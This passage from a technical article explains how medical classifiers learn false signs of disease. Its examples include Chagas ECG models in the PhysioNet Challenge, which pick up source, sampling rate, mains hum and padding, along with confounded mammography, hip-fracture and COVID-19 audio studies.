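Some teams that did not train on the pair also had large gaps between local and hidden scores. *ECG-Based Screening of Chagas Disease Using Deep Residual Networks* describes the two classifiers that Taconné, Magni and colleagues entered as team Chaguys. One was a neural network applied directly to the ECG. The other was a gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, and used 288 measurements such as interval lengths and wave heights.

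| Classifier | Local score | Hidden validation, unofficial phase | Hidden validation, official phase | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.723 | 0.566 | 0.061 | Not entered |
| Gradient boosting | 0.486 | Not entered | 0.088 | 0.076 |

According to the team's final abstract (2025), the test score of 0.076 belongs to the gradient-boosting model, so it should be compared with that model's local score of 0.486. The neural network's score fell further, from 0.723 to 0.061 on hidden validation data.

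A random split of pooled data can't reveal coupling, because the held-out part has it too. A random fifth of SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL contains about 326 positives, all from SaMi-Trop, and about 4,356 negatives, all from PTB-XL. A network that detects only the source scores an AUC of 1 on these held-out recordings. Repeating the split with different fifths gives 1 every time, which makes the result look dependable. The gradient-boosting model went through nested cross-validation, which uses separate splits for choosing settings and for scoring. This guards against over-tuning but not coupling, because every split has the same mixture of sources.

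Hidden data don't help either if they come from the same sources. In March 2025, Sondermann (2025) asked in *Samitrop Labels*, a thread on the Challenge's forum, why half of SaMi-Trop was missing from the training data. The organisers answered that they had put the other half in the validation set for the unofficial phase while they prepared other datasets. They added that a method using the source as a feature might score better there without working better on unseen data. That probably accounts for some of the neural network's 0.566. In June, the organisers told teams that some training sources held only one label and not to expect the same of the hidden data (PhysioNet Challenge, 2025). Reyna and colleagues write that very few teams explicitly dealt with the differences between sources.

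Coupling is unlikely to explain all of the 0.723. On the full training mixture, a perfect detector of SaMi-Trop recordings would find 20% of the positives. To reach 0.723, the network would also have needed to find about 65% of the positives in CODE-15%, which is implausibly high for self-reported labels. The held-out recordings may have had a different mixture, or the same patients may have appeared on both sides of the split, since CODE-15% has 345,779 recordings from 233,770 patients. The paper describes neither the mixture nor how patients were split. The low hidden score may also have causes other than coupling. The network's program gave a negative result to recordings that failed a quality check, and the organisers had added noise to the hidden recordings and filtered them.

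Taconné and colleagues blame errors in the self-reported labels, differences between datasets and the difficulty of the task. Label errors could have weakened the network, but they would usually lower the local score as well, so they don't explain the size of the gap.

In *A ResNet with CBAM Attention Module Ensemble to Detect Chagas Disease*, Sanchez, Perez-Herrero and colleagues split the data more carefully, keeping the same balance of database, age and sex in each part. According to the abstract, they also left PTB-XL out of training. Balancing the databases does not remove the coupling between label and source, because every part still contains SaMi-Trop recordings, which are all positive. Leaving out PTB-XL did remove the differences between German and Brazilian recordings from the training data. The team scored 0.351 on the hidden validation data and 0.217 on the test data, which included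 two further sources.

Holding out a whole source predicts a model's performance on new sources better than splitting the data at random. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, using 103,438 ECGs from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They trained four kinds of classifier to detect 16 heart diagnoses and normal rhythm. Random splitting consistently overestimated performance on a new source, whether the training data came from one source or several. Training on all but one source and testing on the one left out gave estimates with almost no bias, although they varied more.

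The Challenge training set is badly suited to this check because calculating an AUC requires a held-out source with both labels, and only CODE-15% has both. Holding it out leaves SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL for training, and in that pair the source completely determines the label.

Ikurumi (2025), in *OpenHeart*, did almost exactly this by training a small neural network on a single ECG lead, with 803 recordings from each of the two collections. The network reached an AUC of 0.936 in cross-validation but only 0.356 on CODE-15%, which is worse than guessing. Age may be one reason. SaMi-Trop patients are on average three years younger than PTB-XL patients, while people in CODE who reported Chagas disease are older than the rest. A network that used signs of age would therefore have learned the relationship backwards. A model that used only the timing of heartbeats scored 0.683 in cross-validation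 and 0.690 on CODE-15%. Ikurumi attributes the neural network's drop to overfitting. Its score on the hidden test data was 0.056.

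## Recording equipment and file format as false signs of disease

A network can use a recording's source as evidence only if something in the recording reveals it. An ECG usually contains several such marks, because the building's wiring, the machine's filters and the software that saved the file all affect the stored numbers. These marks don't depend on whether the patient has Chagas disease, and they predict the label in the Challenge's training data only because of label-source coupling.

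### The text file beside the signal

The easiest mark for a model to use is outside the signal. In the example file that Reyna and colleagues show on the Challenge's web page, the line "Source: CODE-15%" is directly below the Brazilian woman's Chagas label, and the first line gives the sampling rate, 400 Hz. A program that reads the label from this file can also read the source and sampling rate.

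In a forum post titled *(Mis)using features that are noncasually correlated with the Challenge labels*, the organisers wrote that many algorithms in the unofficial phase had trained on the names and sampling rates of the databases, and warned that these algorithms would do poorly on recordings with new names or rates. In the hidden data they deleted the source line, renamed the files at random and resampled each recording to one of eight rates between 300 and 1,000 Hz. Suppose a decision tree has learned that any rate above 450 Hz means no Chagas disease. Six of the eight rates are above 450 Hz, so the tree would call about three-quarters of the hidden recordings negative, whether or not the patients were infected.

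The sampling rate can also identify the machine within a single health system. In the *CODE II dataset*, a collection of 12-lead ECGs, the sampling rate is 300, 500, 600 or 1,000 Hz depending on the device. If one clinic uses a particular device and sees more patients with the disease, the rate predicts the label.

### Sampling rate inside the signal

Even if the line with the sampling rate is deleted, a network can still detect the rate from the signal. Most networks receive an ECG as rows of numbers with no information about the time between them. The sharp spike in each heartbeat lasts about a tenth of a second, which is 50 numbers at 500 Hz but only 40 at 400 Hz. To a network that processes both the same way, spikes in the German recordings appear 25% wider than in the Brazilian ones, and the heartbeats appear slower. Wide spikes and slow heartbeats are signs of Chagas heart disease,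 so these signs would be exaggerated in the German group, whose labels are all negative.

Resampling corrects this by calculating the values that a machine would have recorded at a different rate. But a recording can contain only frequencies up to half its sampling rate. A signal recorded at 300 Hz contains nothing above 150 Hz, so resampling it to 500 Hz leaves an empty band between 150 and 250 Hz, which a network can detect. PTB-XL, which its publishers resampled from 400 to 500 Hz, probably has an empty band between 200 and 250 Hz. A Brazilian machine that originally sampled at 500 Hz could record signal in that band. Resampling every recording down to a rate no higher than the lowest original one removes the difference but loses some fine detail.

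### Mains hum and filters

Electrical wiring near a patient induces a small alternating voltage in the body and the ECG cables. It appears on the trace as a fine ripple at the mains frequency, which is 50 Hz in Germany and 60 Hz in Brazil, with weaker ripples at multiples such as 100 and 120 Hz. Resampling leaves the ripple at the same frequency and removes it only if the new rate is too low to represent it, which for 60 Hz means below 120 Hz.

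A notch filter removes a narrow band around one frequency. If a team applied a 50 Hz notch to the German recordings and a 60 Hz notch to the Brazilian ones, the notches would identify the country as clearly as the hum did. Applying both notches to every recording avoids this but leaves hum at multiples of 50 and 60 Hz. A low-pass filter that removes everything above 40 Hz would remove the hum at all these frequencies, but it would also blunt the spikes in the signal.

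Many ECG machines filter a recording before saving it, and researchers cannot recover what the filters remove. A notch filter removes a narrow band around the mains frequency, and a filter that suppresses slow drift removes some of the lowest frequencies. Researchers can make recordings from different machines alike only by filtering all of them at least as heavily as the most heavily filtered one.

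Dupont and Povinelli tested whether power-line hum alone could predict the Chagas label. They trained logistic regression classifiers on a single feature from the 50 or 60 Hz part of the spectrum, and these predicted the label better than chance across SaMi-Trop, CODE-15% and PTB-XL. More sophisticated methods picked up the same features.

An above-chance AUC may still mean a small effect on the full training set. A perfect detector of German mains hum would rank every positive recording above every German negative, but German recordings make up only 6% of the negatives. It would have to guess on the other pairs, so its AUC would be about 0.53. The strength of the 60 Hz hum could raise the AUC further if it differs between SaMi-Trop and CODE-15%.

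Dupont and Povinelli suppressed the 50 and 60 Hz features and then looked for other suspicious ones. They trained a decision tree on each feature separately and compared its errors on positives from SaMi-Trop and CODE-15%, then on negatives from PTB-XL and CODE-15%. For each comparison they used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They rejected a feature if its errors differed significantly between two sources with the same label, reasoning that a real sign of Chagas disease should work equally well on positives from either database.

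This test is probably too strict for samples this large. With all 1,631 SaMi-Trop recordings and about 6,444 CODE-15% positives, a gap of only four percentage points is significant at the 5% level, and for the negatives one percentage point is enough. Real signs of disease could easily differ that much between the two groups of positives, because SaMi-Trop recruited people with Chagas heart disease, while many people who reported the infection in CODE-15% may have healthy hearts. Right bundle branch block should be more common in SaMi-Trop for that reason alone, so the test could reject it along with the shortcuts.

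The team's decision tree on spectral features from 0 to 170 Hz had an official score of 0.091. A second tree that also used hand-engineered features scored 0.150, while the median across all teams on the hidden validation data was 0.279. On the test data the team averaged 0.112 and came 36th of 40. These scores are not evidence that removing the hum was a mistake, because the higher-ranked teams mostly used neural networks, which can learn far more from the shape of a heartbeat than a decision tree can. Instead of removing the hum, the winners added artificial mains noise to their training recordings.

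### Gain, length and padding

An ECG file stores whole numbers, and its *gain* is the number of units that stand for one millivolt. The example file from CODE-15% has a gain of 1,000, and its first value in lead I is 7,767, or 7.767 millivolts. With a gain of 400, the same voltage would be stored as 3,107. A program that skips the conversion to millivolts therefore learns from the software's gain setting. Researchers usually prevent this by standardising each lead, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of the gain, but also the true height of the heartbeat, which doctors use in diagnosis.

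Record length causes a less obvious problem. PTB-XL recordings all last ten seconds, while the Brazilian recordings last about seven or ten. According to the data pages for *Sami-Trop* (2021) and *CODE-15%*, the publishers made the Brazilian recordings equally long by adding zeros at both ends until each lead had 4,096 values. A seven-second recording at 400 Hz has 2,800 values, so it gets 648 zeros at the beginning and 648 at the end. Almost a third of the file is then a flat line, 1.6 seconds on each side of the heartbeats.

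When a team trains only on SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL, every recording with long flat ends from padding is positive, so a network can classify those recordings correctly from the padding alone. Adding CODE-15% weakens the link because it also has short recordings, mostly labeled negative. Padding still predicts the label, though, if short recordings are more common in one Brazilian source than in the other.

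If a team pads a recording before standardising it, the zeros lower the standard deviation by about 17%, and dividing by this smaller number makes every heartbeat about 21% taller. The heartbeats stay taller even if the team later removes the zeros. The organisers supplied a random forest as example code, intended only to show how to read the files, which used each lead's mean and standard deviation along with age and sex. Padding changes both the mean and the standard deviation, so a team that built on this code would have used measurements affected by padding.

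Reyna and colleagues therefore trimmed the Challenge files, deleting values at either end where all twelve leads were zero. This restores the original length, but most networks need inputs of a fixed size, so the problem returns if a team pads the short recordings again. Singstad and colleagues avoided the problem by cutting every recording to seven seconds. At a pulse of 60, this removes about three of the ten heartbeats in a ten-second recording, making an occasional irregular beat easier to miss.

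Their preparation also removed several other marks. They resampled everything to 100 Hz, which removes the 60 Hz hum if the resampling program filters the signal properly. Otherwise, the hum reappears as a false ripple at 40 Hz. Even so, their network trained from scratch on SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL did about as well as random ranking on the hidden validation data. Hum and length are therefore unlikely to fully explain that failure. German and Brazilian recordings probably still differed below 50 Hz because of differences in the machines' filters or the patients' hearts.

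### What survives resampling and standardising

The organisers tested how well a recording's source could still be identified after the usual preparation. They resampled ECGs from all six Challenge sources to 250 Hz and standardised each lead, so that sampling rate and gain could not identify the source. They then calculated power spectra, which show the signal's strength at each frequency, by averaging the spectra of overlapping stretches of each signal (Welch's method). They trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict the source from these spectra.

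The organisers reported results for 1,200 ECGs, 200 from each source, in a confusion matrix, a grid that shows how often the forest assigned recordings from each source to each of the six. It assigned most recordings correctly, whereas guessing would have been right about one time in six. It mainly confused sources with similar spectra, such as REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3, and the organisers suggest that these two may share patterns or similar hardware. The paper does not state whether the forest was trained on these ECGs, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

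The organisers measured how much each frequency helped the trees to separate the sources. The most important bands were 0–3 Hz, 50–70 Hz and 115–125 Hz, with peaks near 60 and 120 Hz. The organisers attribute the peaks to mains interference.

Mains frequency can't explain the whole result, because five of the six sources are Brazilian and therefore have 60 Hz hum. Among those five, the forest must have relied on something else, such as the strength of the hum, which depends on the wiring, the electrodes and the machine's filter. A recording sampled at 250 Hz can't hold frequencies above 125 Hz, and resampling programs weaken the signal near that limit. Some of the difference in the 115–125 Hz band may therefore come from resampling recordings that had different original rates.

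The 0–3 Hz band is harder to interpret because it contains both the slow drift caused by breathing and loose electrodes, which some machines filter out, and the heart rate itself, since 60 to 180 beats a minute is 1 to 3 Hz. Chagas disease often slows the heart, and everyone in SaMi-Trop has Chagas heart disease, so some of the signal that identifies recordings from that source may be a real effect of the disease. Deleting this band to hide the source would also remove medical information.

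In May 2025 Angus Nicolson, of the second-placed team, wrote on the Challenge's forum that telling datasets apart can be easier than detecting disease within one source. The organisers, posting as PhysioNet Challenge, agreed. They altered the hidden recordings so that signs of a recording's source learned from the training data would be of little use. They changed the sampling rates, and varied the gain and the stored value that represents zero volts while keeping the actual voltages the same. They also applied filters with randomly chosen settings between 40 and 90 Hz, and added noise from drift, electrode movement or muscle activity, with a target amplitude of 0.3% to 1% of the signal's.

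The training files kept most of their marks, however, so a network could still learn to use them.

### Mammograms from three collections

Medical images also retain marks of their origin, even after careful preparation. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared mammograms from three public collections. The first, from a breast-screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, has 5,997 exams, of which 149 are marked as suspicious (2.5%, although the paper prints 1.29%). The other two, CBIS-DDSM and the Chinese collection CMMD, contain biopsy-confirmed abnormalities and no normal screening exams. The CBIS-DDSM images are scans of old film, while the images in the other collections are digital.

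The researchers rescaled the brightness of every image to run from 0 to 1, cropped the image to the breast, set the background to zero and flipped right breasts so that all images faced the same direction. A network already trained on mammograms then converted each image into a list of numbers. The researchers kept this network fixed and trained only a simple final layer on the numbers. In one test, the final layer learned to predict which collection an image came from.

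It correctly identified the source of 99.7% of the Newfoundland images, 98.8% of the CBIS-DDSM images and 100% of the CMMD images, with an average AUC of 0.9998. The network had never been adjusted to these three collections, so its general description of a mammogram already contained the information about origin. Some of that information comes from differences other than equipment, such as the women's ages and breast density and how many images show an abnormality. Film grain probably makes CBIS-DDSM easy to recognise, but the two digital collections were just as easy to tell apart.

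The researchers ran that test to explain the results of an earlier experiment, in which they had trained the final layer to find suspicious exams. They began with the Newfoundland data alone, then added abnormal cases from CMMD and CBIS-DDSM. All the negatives still came from Newfoundland. The table shows AUC and sensitivity on Newfoundland test images, and AUC on test sets that also included abnormal images from the added collections.

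| Training data | AUC, Newfoundland | Sensitivity, Newfoundland | AUC, mixed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 0.66 | Not applicable |
| With CMMD abnormal cases | 0.644 | 0.55 | 0.653 |
| With CBIS-DDSM abnormal cases | 0.640 | 0.55 | 0.651 |
| With both | 0.620 | 0.53 | 0.648 |

Adding cases of disease made the classifier worse at finding disease in the screening programme. All three drops in performance were statistically significant, but the significance test treated the four views in each exam as independent, and the Newfoundland test set probably had no more than about 30 suspicious exams.

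Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues think the added cases led the classifier to detect the source of an image instead of the abnormality, but their results on mixed test sets are hard to reconcile with that explanation. A classifier that recognised CMMD images would rank nearly all of them above the Newfoundland negatives. If the researchers held out a fifth of CMMD's 1,775 patients for testing, those patients would outnumber the suspicious Newfoundland exams by more than ten to one, and the AUC should have been about 0.97 instead of 0.653. The experiment shows that the final layer could have used the source, but not that it did. The added cases may instead have taught the classifier to look for obvious tumours, which are rare in screening, although that should also have raised the mixed score.

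### Hip fractures and the X-ray machine

An older study, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), provides evidence that a network did rely on such marks. It used 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system whose chest X-rays appeared in the pneumonia study. The hip X-rays were taken between 2008 and 2016 on 12 machines from four manufacturers. About 3% showed a fracture, according to a program that read the radiologists' reports.

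The researchers reduced each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and standardised its brightness. A network trained on everyday photographs converted it into 2,048 numbers, which they condensed to ten. Before they trained anything on fractures, the X-ray machine was already the largest source of variation between the images and the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. They then trained simple classifiers on the ten numbers to predict fracture and 19 other things about the patient or the hospital visit. The classifiers had an AUC of 1.00 for the machine's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.78 for fracture.

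Being able to predict the machine perfectly does not prove that the fracture classifier used that information. To test whether it did, the researchers built new test sets in which fractures were no longer linked to the other variables. For each of the 207 test X-rays with a fracture, they looked for one without a fracture from as similar a patient as possible. They first matched on age and sex, then added more variables. They used the same classifier throughout.

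| How the test X-rays were chosen | X-rays | Fracture AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All test X-rays | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Equal numbers with and without fracture, chosen at random | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent fall | 416 | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables, including the machine | 411 | 0.52 |

With full matching, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.58, so the classifier did no better than chance. Choosing X-rays at random had no effect, so the smaller test set and the higher share of fractures did not cause the drop in performance. A careful researcher might match only on age and sex, and would then miss the problem almost entirely.

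A classifier given only hospital variables, such as the department, the machine and whether the order was marked as a priority, had an AUC of 0.89, higher than the classifier given the X-ray. Adding the X-ray to those variables did not improve performance.

This network had a poor chance of learning what a fracture looks like. It had only 572 fracture images for training, and shrinking an X-ray to 299 pixels can erase a thin crack. Reducing each image to the ten numbers that varied most, mainly because of the machine, probably discarded much of the remaining evidence of fracture. Silent Chagas infection is hard to learn for a similar reason, because the disease affects the recording only faintly and much less than the machine does.

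A network can avoid this dependence. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on a hip-fracture network developed at the University of Adelaide in Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That network was trained on about twice as many images, and 12% of its X-rays showed a fracture. A separate network first located the hip joint and cropped the image around it, removing the edges where machines often leave marks. The classifier then received the joint at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. However, the Adelaide data included fewer variables to match on, which made the test easier to pass.

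In the Mount Sinai data, the effects of the machine and the patient were also hard to separate. Matching patients on their symptoms evened out the odds of fracture between the two most heavily used machines, even before any matching on the machine. This suggests that symptoms influenced which machine took a patient's X-ray.

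## Patient population and recruitment as false signs of disease

Even if one machine had recorded every ECG in the Challenge, a network could still learn to tell the sources apart because their patients differ. Reyna and colleagues report the age and sex of the patients in each training source.

| Training source | Labels | Mean age | Middle half of ages | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | All negative | 62.8 | 50–72 | 47.9% |
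| SaMi-Trop | All positive | 59.4 | 50–69 | 67.3% |
| CODE-15% | 1.92% positive | 53.2 | 37–70 | 59.7% |

Women make up two-thirds of SaMi-Trop but less than half of PTB-XL. In a training set of only these two sources, guessing that women have Chagas disease and men do not would give an AUC of about 0.60. In CODE, 63% of the people who reported the disease are women, compared with 60% of the others, so the same guess would give an AUC of about 0.52. A network can use this false clue even if sex is not an input, because sex, like age, affects the shape of the ECG.

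The reason for making a recording matters too. *CODE-II* (2025) describes a newer Brazilian ECG collection with a separate test set of 8,475 patients. Chagas disease appears in the medical history of 14.4% of them, about seven times the share in CODE-15%, although their mean age, 55.5, is only about two years higher. Pooling the two collections would create a link between source and disease that comes from a decision about which exams to include.

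### Balancing age and sex across splits

Sanchez and colleagues split their data so that every part had the same mix of ages and sexes. This does not remove the link between age and the label, just as balancing the databases does not remove the link between source and label. If 3% of people over 60 and 1% of younger people have a positive label, those percentages hold in every part, so a network that relies on age predicts better throughout.

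To restrict the use of age, the team also split the patients at 60 and trained a separate group of networks on each side, so that no network could gain by telling a 75-year-old from a 30-year-old. After the same ten rounds of training, this version scored 0.345 on the hidden validation data and a single network trained on everyone scored 0.351, a difference too small to be meaningful. Splitting by age also has a drawback, because the Challenge ranks all patients in one list and scores from the two groups of networks may not be comparable.

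The single network scored 0.361 locally, close to its hidden validation score. The team took this as a sign that their balanced evaluation was reliable, but their average on the final test was much lower.

### Two routes into one study

Classifiers in a British study of COVID-19 learned from how participants were recruited, even though the labels were laboratory-confirmed and everyone's recordings were collected through the same online survey. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, tested whether a program could detect the infection from the sound of a person's voice or cough. They used recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had tested positive by PCR, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material.

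*A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (Budd, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes recordings from volunteers recruited in two ways. Some came through REACT-1, a survey that sent swab tests to randomly chosen people in England to estimate how common the infection was. Others came through NHS Test and Trace, the national testing service for people who had symptoms, had been close to a case or had a positive rapid test. Both groups took the same survey, in which they read a sentence aloud, breathed out sharply and coughed. A random sample of the population contains few infected people, so the researchers used Test and Trace to find more, and at first invited mainly people who had tested positive.

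In *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022) counted the results for the 37,018 usable submissions up to late November 2021.

| Route | Tested positive | Tested negative |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |

A baseline that uses only recruitment source, ranking everyone from Test and Trace above everyone from REACT-1, has an AUC of 0.97 on these people. The two groups sounded different, although the recruitment route itself is not audible. About 97% of the people who tested positive reported symptoms, compared with 23% of those who tested negative, and the median age of those who tested positive was 12 years lower.

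A COVID-19 classifier most needs examples from people who are ill with something else. These people are common in ordinary life, but the study had few of them because Test and Trace initially invited few people with negative results. A classifier could therefore score well on the study's data by treating any hoarse voice or blocked nose as COVID-19.

### What was left after matching

Coppock and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier. The best was a large neural network pretrained on more than two million audio clips, and it did best on the spoken sentence. When the volunteers were split randomly into training and test groups, its AUC was 0.846 (95% confidence interval 0.838 to 0.854).

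The researchers then built a test set that matched each infected person with an uninfected person of the same gender and ten-year age band, who had been recruited by the same route and had given the same answers about cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and having any symptom at all (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022, preprint). Each group had 907 people. On this set, the same network had an AUC of 0.619 (0.594 to 0.644). On a second matched set, of people who joined later, its AUC was 0.621.

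Training on matched data did not help much either. A network trained on 2,599 infected and 2,599 uninfected people with similar symptoms reached 0.635 on the first matched test set and 0.604 on the second. This network should have found any strong sign of COVID-19 in the voice that the link with symptoms had masked, although it had less than a tenth of the data used in the random split.

Whether volunteers had symptoms explains most of the original result. Coppock and colleagues calculated that this information alone would give an AUC of 0.85 on the full dataset, the same as the network's.

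Even the remaining AUC of 0.62 may not come from the infection. Pigoli and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the volunteers' recorded details, such as age and symptoms, without any audio. Its AUC was 0.95 on a random split and 0.59 on a matched test set, where a simple audio classifier had an AUC of 0.60. The matching covered only some of the recorded details and left out fever and loss of taste, for example, so the two groups probably still differed in how ill they were.

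In another check, Coppock and colleagues replaced the sound features of each infected person with those of the most similar uninfected person. This should have removed anything specific to COVID-19 and lowered the AUC to 0.5, but the simple audio classifier's AUC was still 0.55. They take this as a sign that some unmeasured difference between the groups remained, though they call the result inconclusive.

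### Against a symptom checker

Matching on symptoms is a strict test because COVID-19 causes coughs. A classifier that detects a cough is using a real effect of the infection, and matching removes that effect along with the false signs of disease. The AUC of 0.62 therefore measures how much the voice adds to what people can report themselves. It underestimates how well the classifier would separate infected from uninfected people in the general population.

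To estimate that, the researchers drew test sets that resembled the general population, with equal numbers of men and women and the same ages in both groups. They assumed that 65% of infected people had symptoms and varied the share among uninfected people. They compared the audio network with a classifier that used only a questionnaire on symptoms, age and similar details, and with one that used both the audio and the questionnaire.

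| Uninfected people with symptoms | Audio, AUC | Questionnaire, AUC | Both, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| 20% | 0.733 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| 30% | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.761 |

The questionnaire outperformed the audio in every comparison. Adding audio to it raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.03, and the gain in the middle row is far too large to be due to chance. The title's "no evidence of improved" screening therefore applies to audio used in place of a questionnaire. The small gain from using both could reflect a real sound of COVID-19, or how severe the symptoms were, which a yes-or-no question doesn't capture. Neither the questionnaire alone nor the combination was better in all conditions when the infections a test would prevent were weighed against the harm of isolating people needlessly.

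### Earlier cough classifiers

By July 2022, Coppock and colleagues had found 93 papers reporting that audio could reveal COVID-19. Of these, 75 reported an AUC or a similar score above 0.75, and 44 reported one above 0.90. Most of the public datasets that Budd and colleagues list rely at least partly on self-reported labels.

Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described one of the best-known classifiers in *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*. They collected coughs from 5,320 people through a website in April and May 2020. According to Pigoli and colleagues, most of the labels were self-reported, and the classifier reportedly detected every infected person without symptoms, at a specificity of 83.2%. Pigoli and colleagues say it is unclear whether those people were excluded from the training data, and they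 found no information on age or region that would show how the groups differed.

Pigoli and colleagues also discuss a 2020 study by Brown and colleagues, which had 6,613 participants and reported an AUC of 0.80. Its uninfected volunteers came from countries where COVID-19 was rare at the time. As with the German ECGs, this makes the negative labels more likely to be correct, but it also lets a classifier use accent and mother tongue as signs of infection. Pigoli and colleagues suggest choosing uninfected people from a country with many cases instead.

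The British study's recruitment gave it many PCR-confirmed cases but also tied its labels more closely to symptoms than in an app-based dataset collected by Han and colleagues, so the better labels did not make the British data safer to learn from. In the app dataset, volunteers reported their own test results, and 84% of those who reported a positive result had symptoms, against 49% of the rest. A yes-or-no symptom question would therefore have an AUC of about 0.68 there, compared with 0.85 in the British study. On the app data, Han and colleagues' audio network had an AUC of 0.66 and the British network had 0.68, while a questionnaire-based classifier had 0.81.

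### Volunteers in phone studies

People who volunteer for a study of their own disease often differ from those who volunteer as healthy controls. *High Frequency Remote Monitoring of Parkinson's Disease via Smartphone* (2016) compared 121 people with Parkinson's disease, whose mean age was 57.6, with 105 controls, whose mean age was 45.5. If ages in both groups roughly follow a bell curve, ranking the volunteers by age alone would give an AUC of about 0.75, without any data on how they walked or tapped the screen. More of the patients had also taken part in a Parkinson's study before (46% against 10%), so they may have been more practised at the tasks.

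The larger mPower study also relied on volunteers with phones, who reported their own diagnoses. Of the 6,805 people who completed its enrolment survey, 1,087 said a professional had diagnosed them with Parkinson's disease, according to *Mixed-Response State-Space Model for Analyzing Multi-Dimensional Digital Phenotypes* (2023). *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) examined 796 cases and 3,148 controls from the study and found that two standard ways of adjusting for age did not completely stop a classifier from learning age.

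Removing the influence of age can make a classifier look worse even when it makes the classifier more dependable. In *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (2020), which also used phone data on Parkinson's disease, every adjustment for age lowered the AUC when the test volunteers resembled the training volunteers. But when the relationship between age and disease changed, the unadjusted classifier's AUC changed most.

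A classifier for Parkinson's disease should sometimes ignore age, even though older people are more likely to have the disease. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) describes a case in which most of the patients in the training data are old and most of the controls are young, but the classifier will be used only on older people, among whom age has no link with the disease. A classifier that relied on age would flag nearly everyone in that group.

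### When age is evidence

The same problem arises for Chagas disease, and the disease's relationship with age depends on how researchers recruited people. The table uses figures from Jidling and colleagues, except in the last row, which uses the ages the organisers give for the Challenge's training files. The final column is a rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped age distributions.

| People compared | Mean age, negative | Mean age, positive | AUC from ranking the oldest first |
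|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA-Brasil, civil servants | 52.1 | 57.4 | 0.66 |
| CODE, clinic patients (self-reported) | 52 | 59 | 0.62 |
| REDS-II, blood donors | 58.2 | 56.1 | 0.44 |
| SaMi-Trop, people who had reported Chagas disease | 64.0 | 59.2 | 0.40 |
| PTB-XL negatives and SaMi-Trop positives | 62.8 | 59.4 | 0.44 |

Chagas infection usually lasts for life, and older people have had more years to catch it. *Feasibility of a Combined Mobile-Health Electrocardiographic and Rapid Diagnostic Test Screening*, a community study in which 98 of 140 people tested positive, found that infection became steadily more common with age. The reversed relationships between age and infection come from how people were recruited. REDS-II compared infected and uninfected donors of similar ages, and many of the uninfected people in SaMi-Trop were probably older patients with other heart problems.

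Age is strong evidence of infection in ELSA-Brasil, the source closest to a national screening programme. Age alone gives an AUC of 0.66, higher than the 0.598 that Reyna and colleagues obtained by averaging the ten best programs in the Challenge. By the same rough calculation, the oldest 5% of participants would include about 14% of the infected people, while the 5% ranked highest by the winning entry included 12.5%. A team that removed all information about age to avoid a shortcut would have lost one of the best clues in this source. The validation scores would not have revealed the loss, because they came from REDS-II, where age is slightly misleading.

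Other facts about a patient's life can be even more useful. *Machine learning for predicting Chagas disease infection in rural areas of Brazil* (Ghilardi, Silva and colleagues, 2024) predicted antibody results for 2,006 people in two municipalities in Minas Gerais from age, sex, family history, insect bites and whether a person had lived in a mud or wooden house. About 10% had antibodies. Without any ECG, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.772 on a held-out quarter of the people. People can catch the infection from insects that live in mud and wooden houses, but none of these facts is an effect of the infection on the body.

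Region can also be good evidence. In *Prevalence, Clinical Staging and Risk for Blood-Borne Transmission of Chagas Disease*, a study of Latin American migrants in Geneva, people from Bolivia had about 33 times the odds of infection of the other participants, after adjustment for other factors (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 147.5). A doctor in Geneva should take a patient's country of origin into account. A network that has learned to separate Brazilian from German ECGs also uses region, but it gives every patient in a Brazilian clinic the same answer.

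### Checking the association where the model will be used

A feature is legitimate evidence if it changes the odds of disease by about as much in the clinic that will use the model as it did in the training data. For a yes-or-no feature, the comparison uses an *odds ratio*:

odds ratio = (odds of disease with the feature) / (odds of disease without it).

An odds ratio of 1 means that the feature is useless for prediction. The table gives odds ratios for three features from the datasets above. The figures for age are the change in the odds for each ten years, again assuming bell-shaped distributions.

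| Feature | Odds ratio in the training data | Odds ratio in a more realistic group |
|---|---|---|
| Any symptom, for COVID-19 | About 70 (British audio study) | About 7 (simulated general population) |
| Being a woman, for Chagas disease | 2.2 (SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL) | 1.1 (CODE) or 1.0 (REDS-II) |
| Being ten years older, for Chagas disease | 0.9 (SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL) | 1.9 (ELSA-Brasil) |

In this example, sex is almost purely a shortcut, and age is associated with infection in the wrong direction. Symptoms are harder to classify because they are real evidence of COVID-19, but the British recruitment made that evidence look about ten times as strong as it would be in the simulated population. A classifier trained on those data would be far too confident that people without symptoms are uninfected, although about a third of infected people in that population have none. Checking only the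 direction of each feature's association with infection would miss this error.

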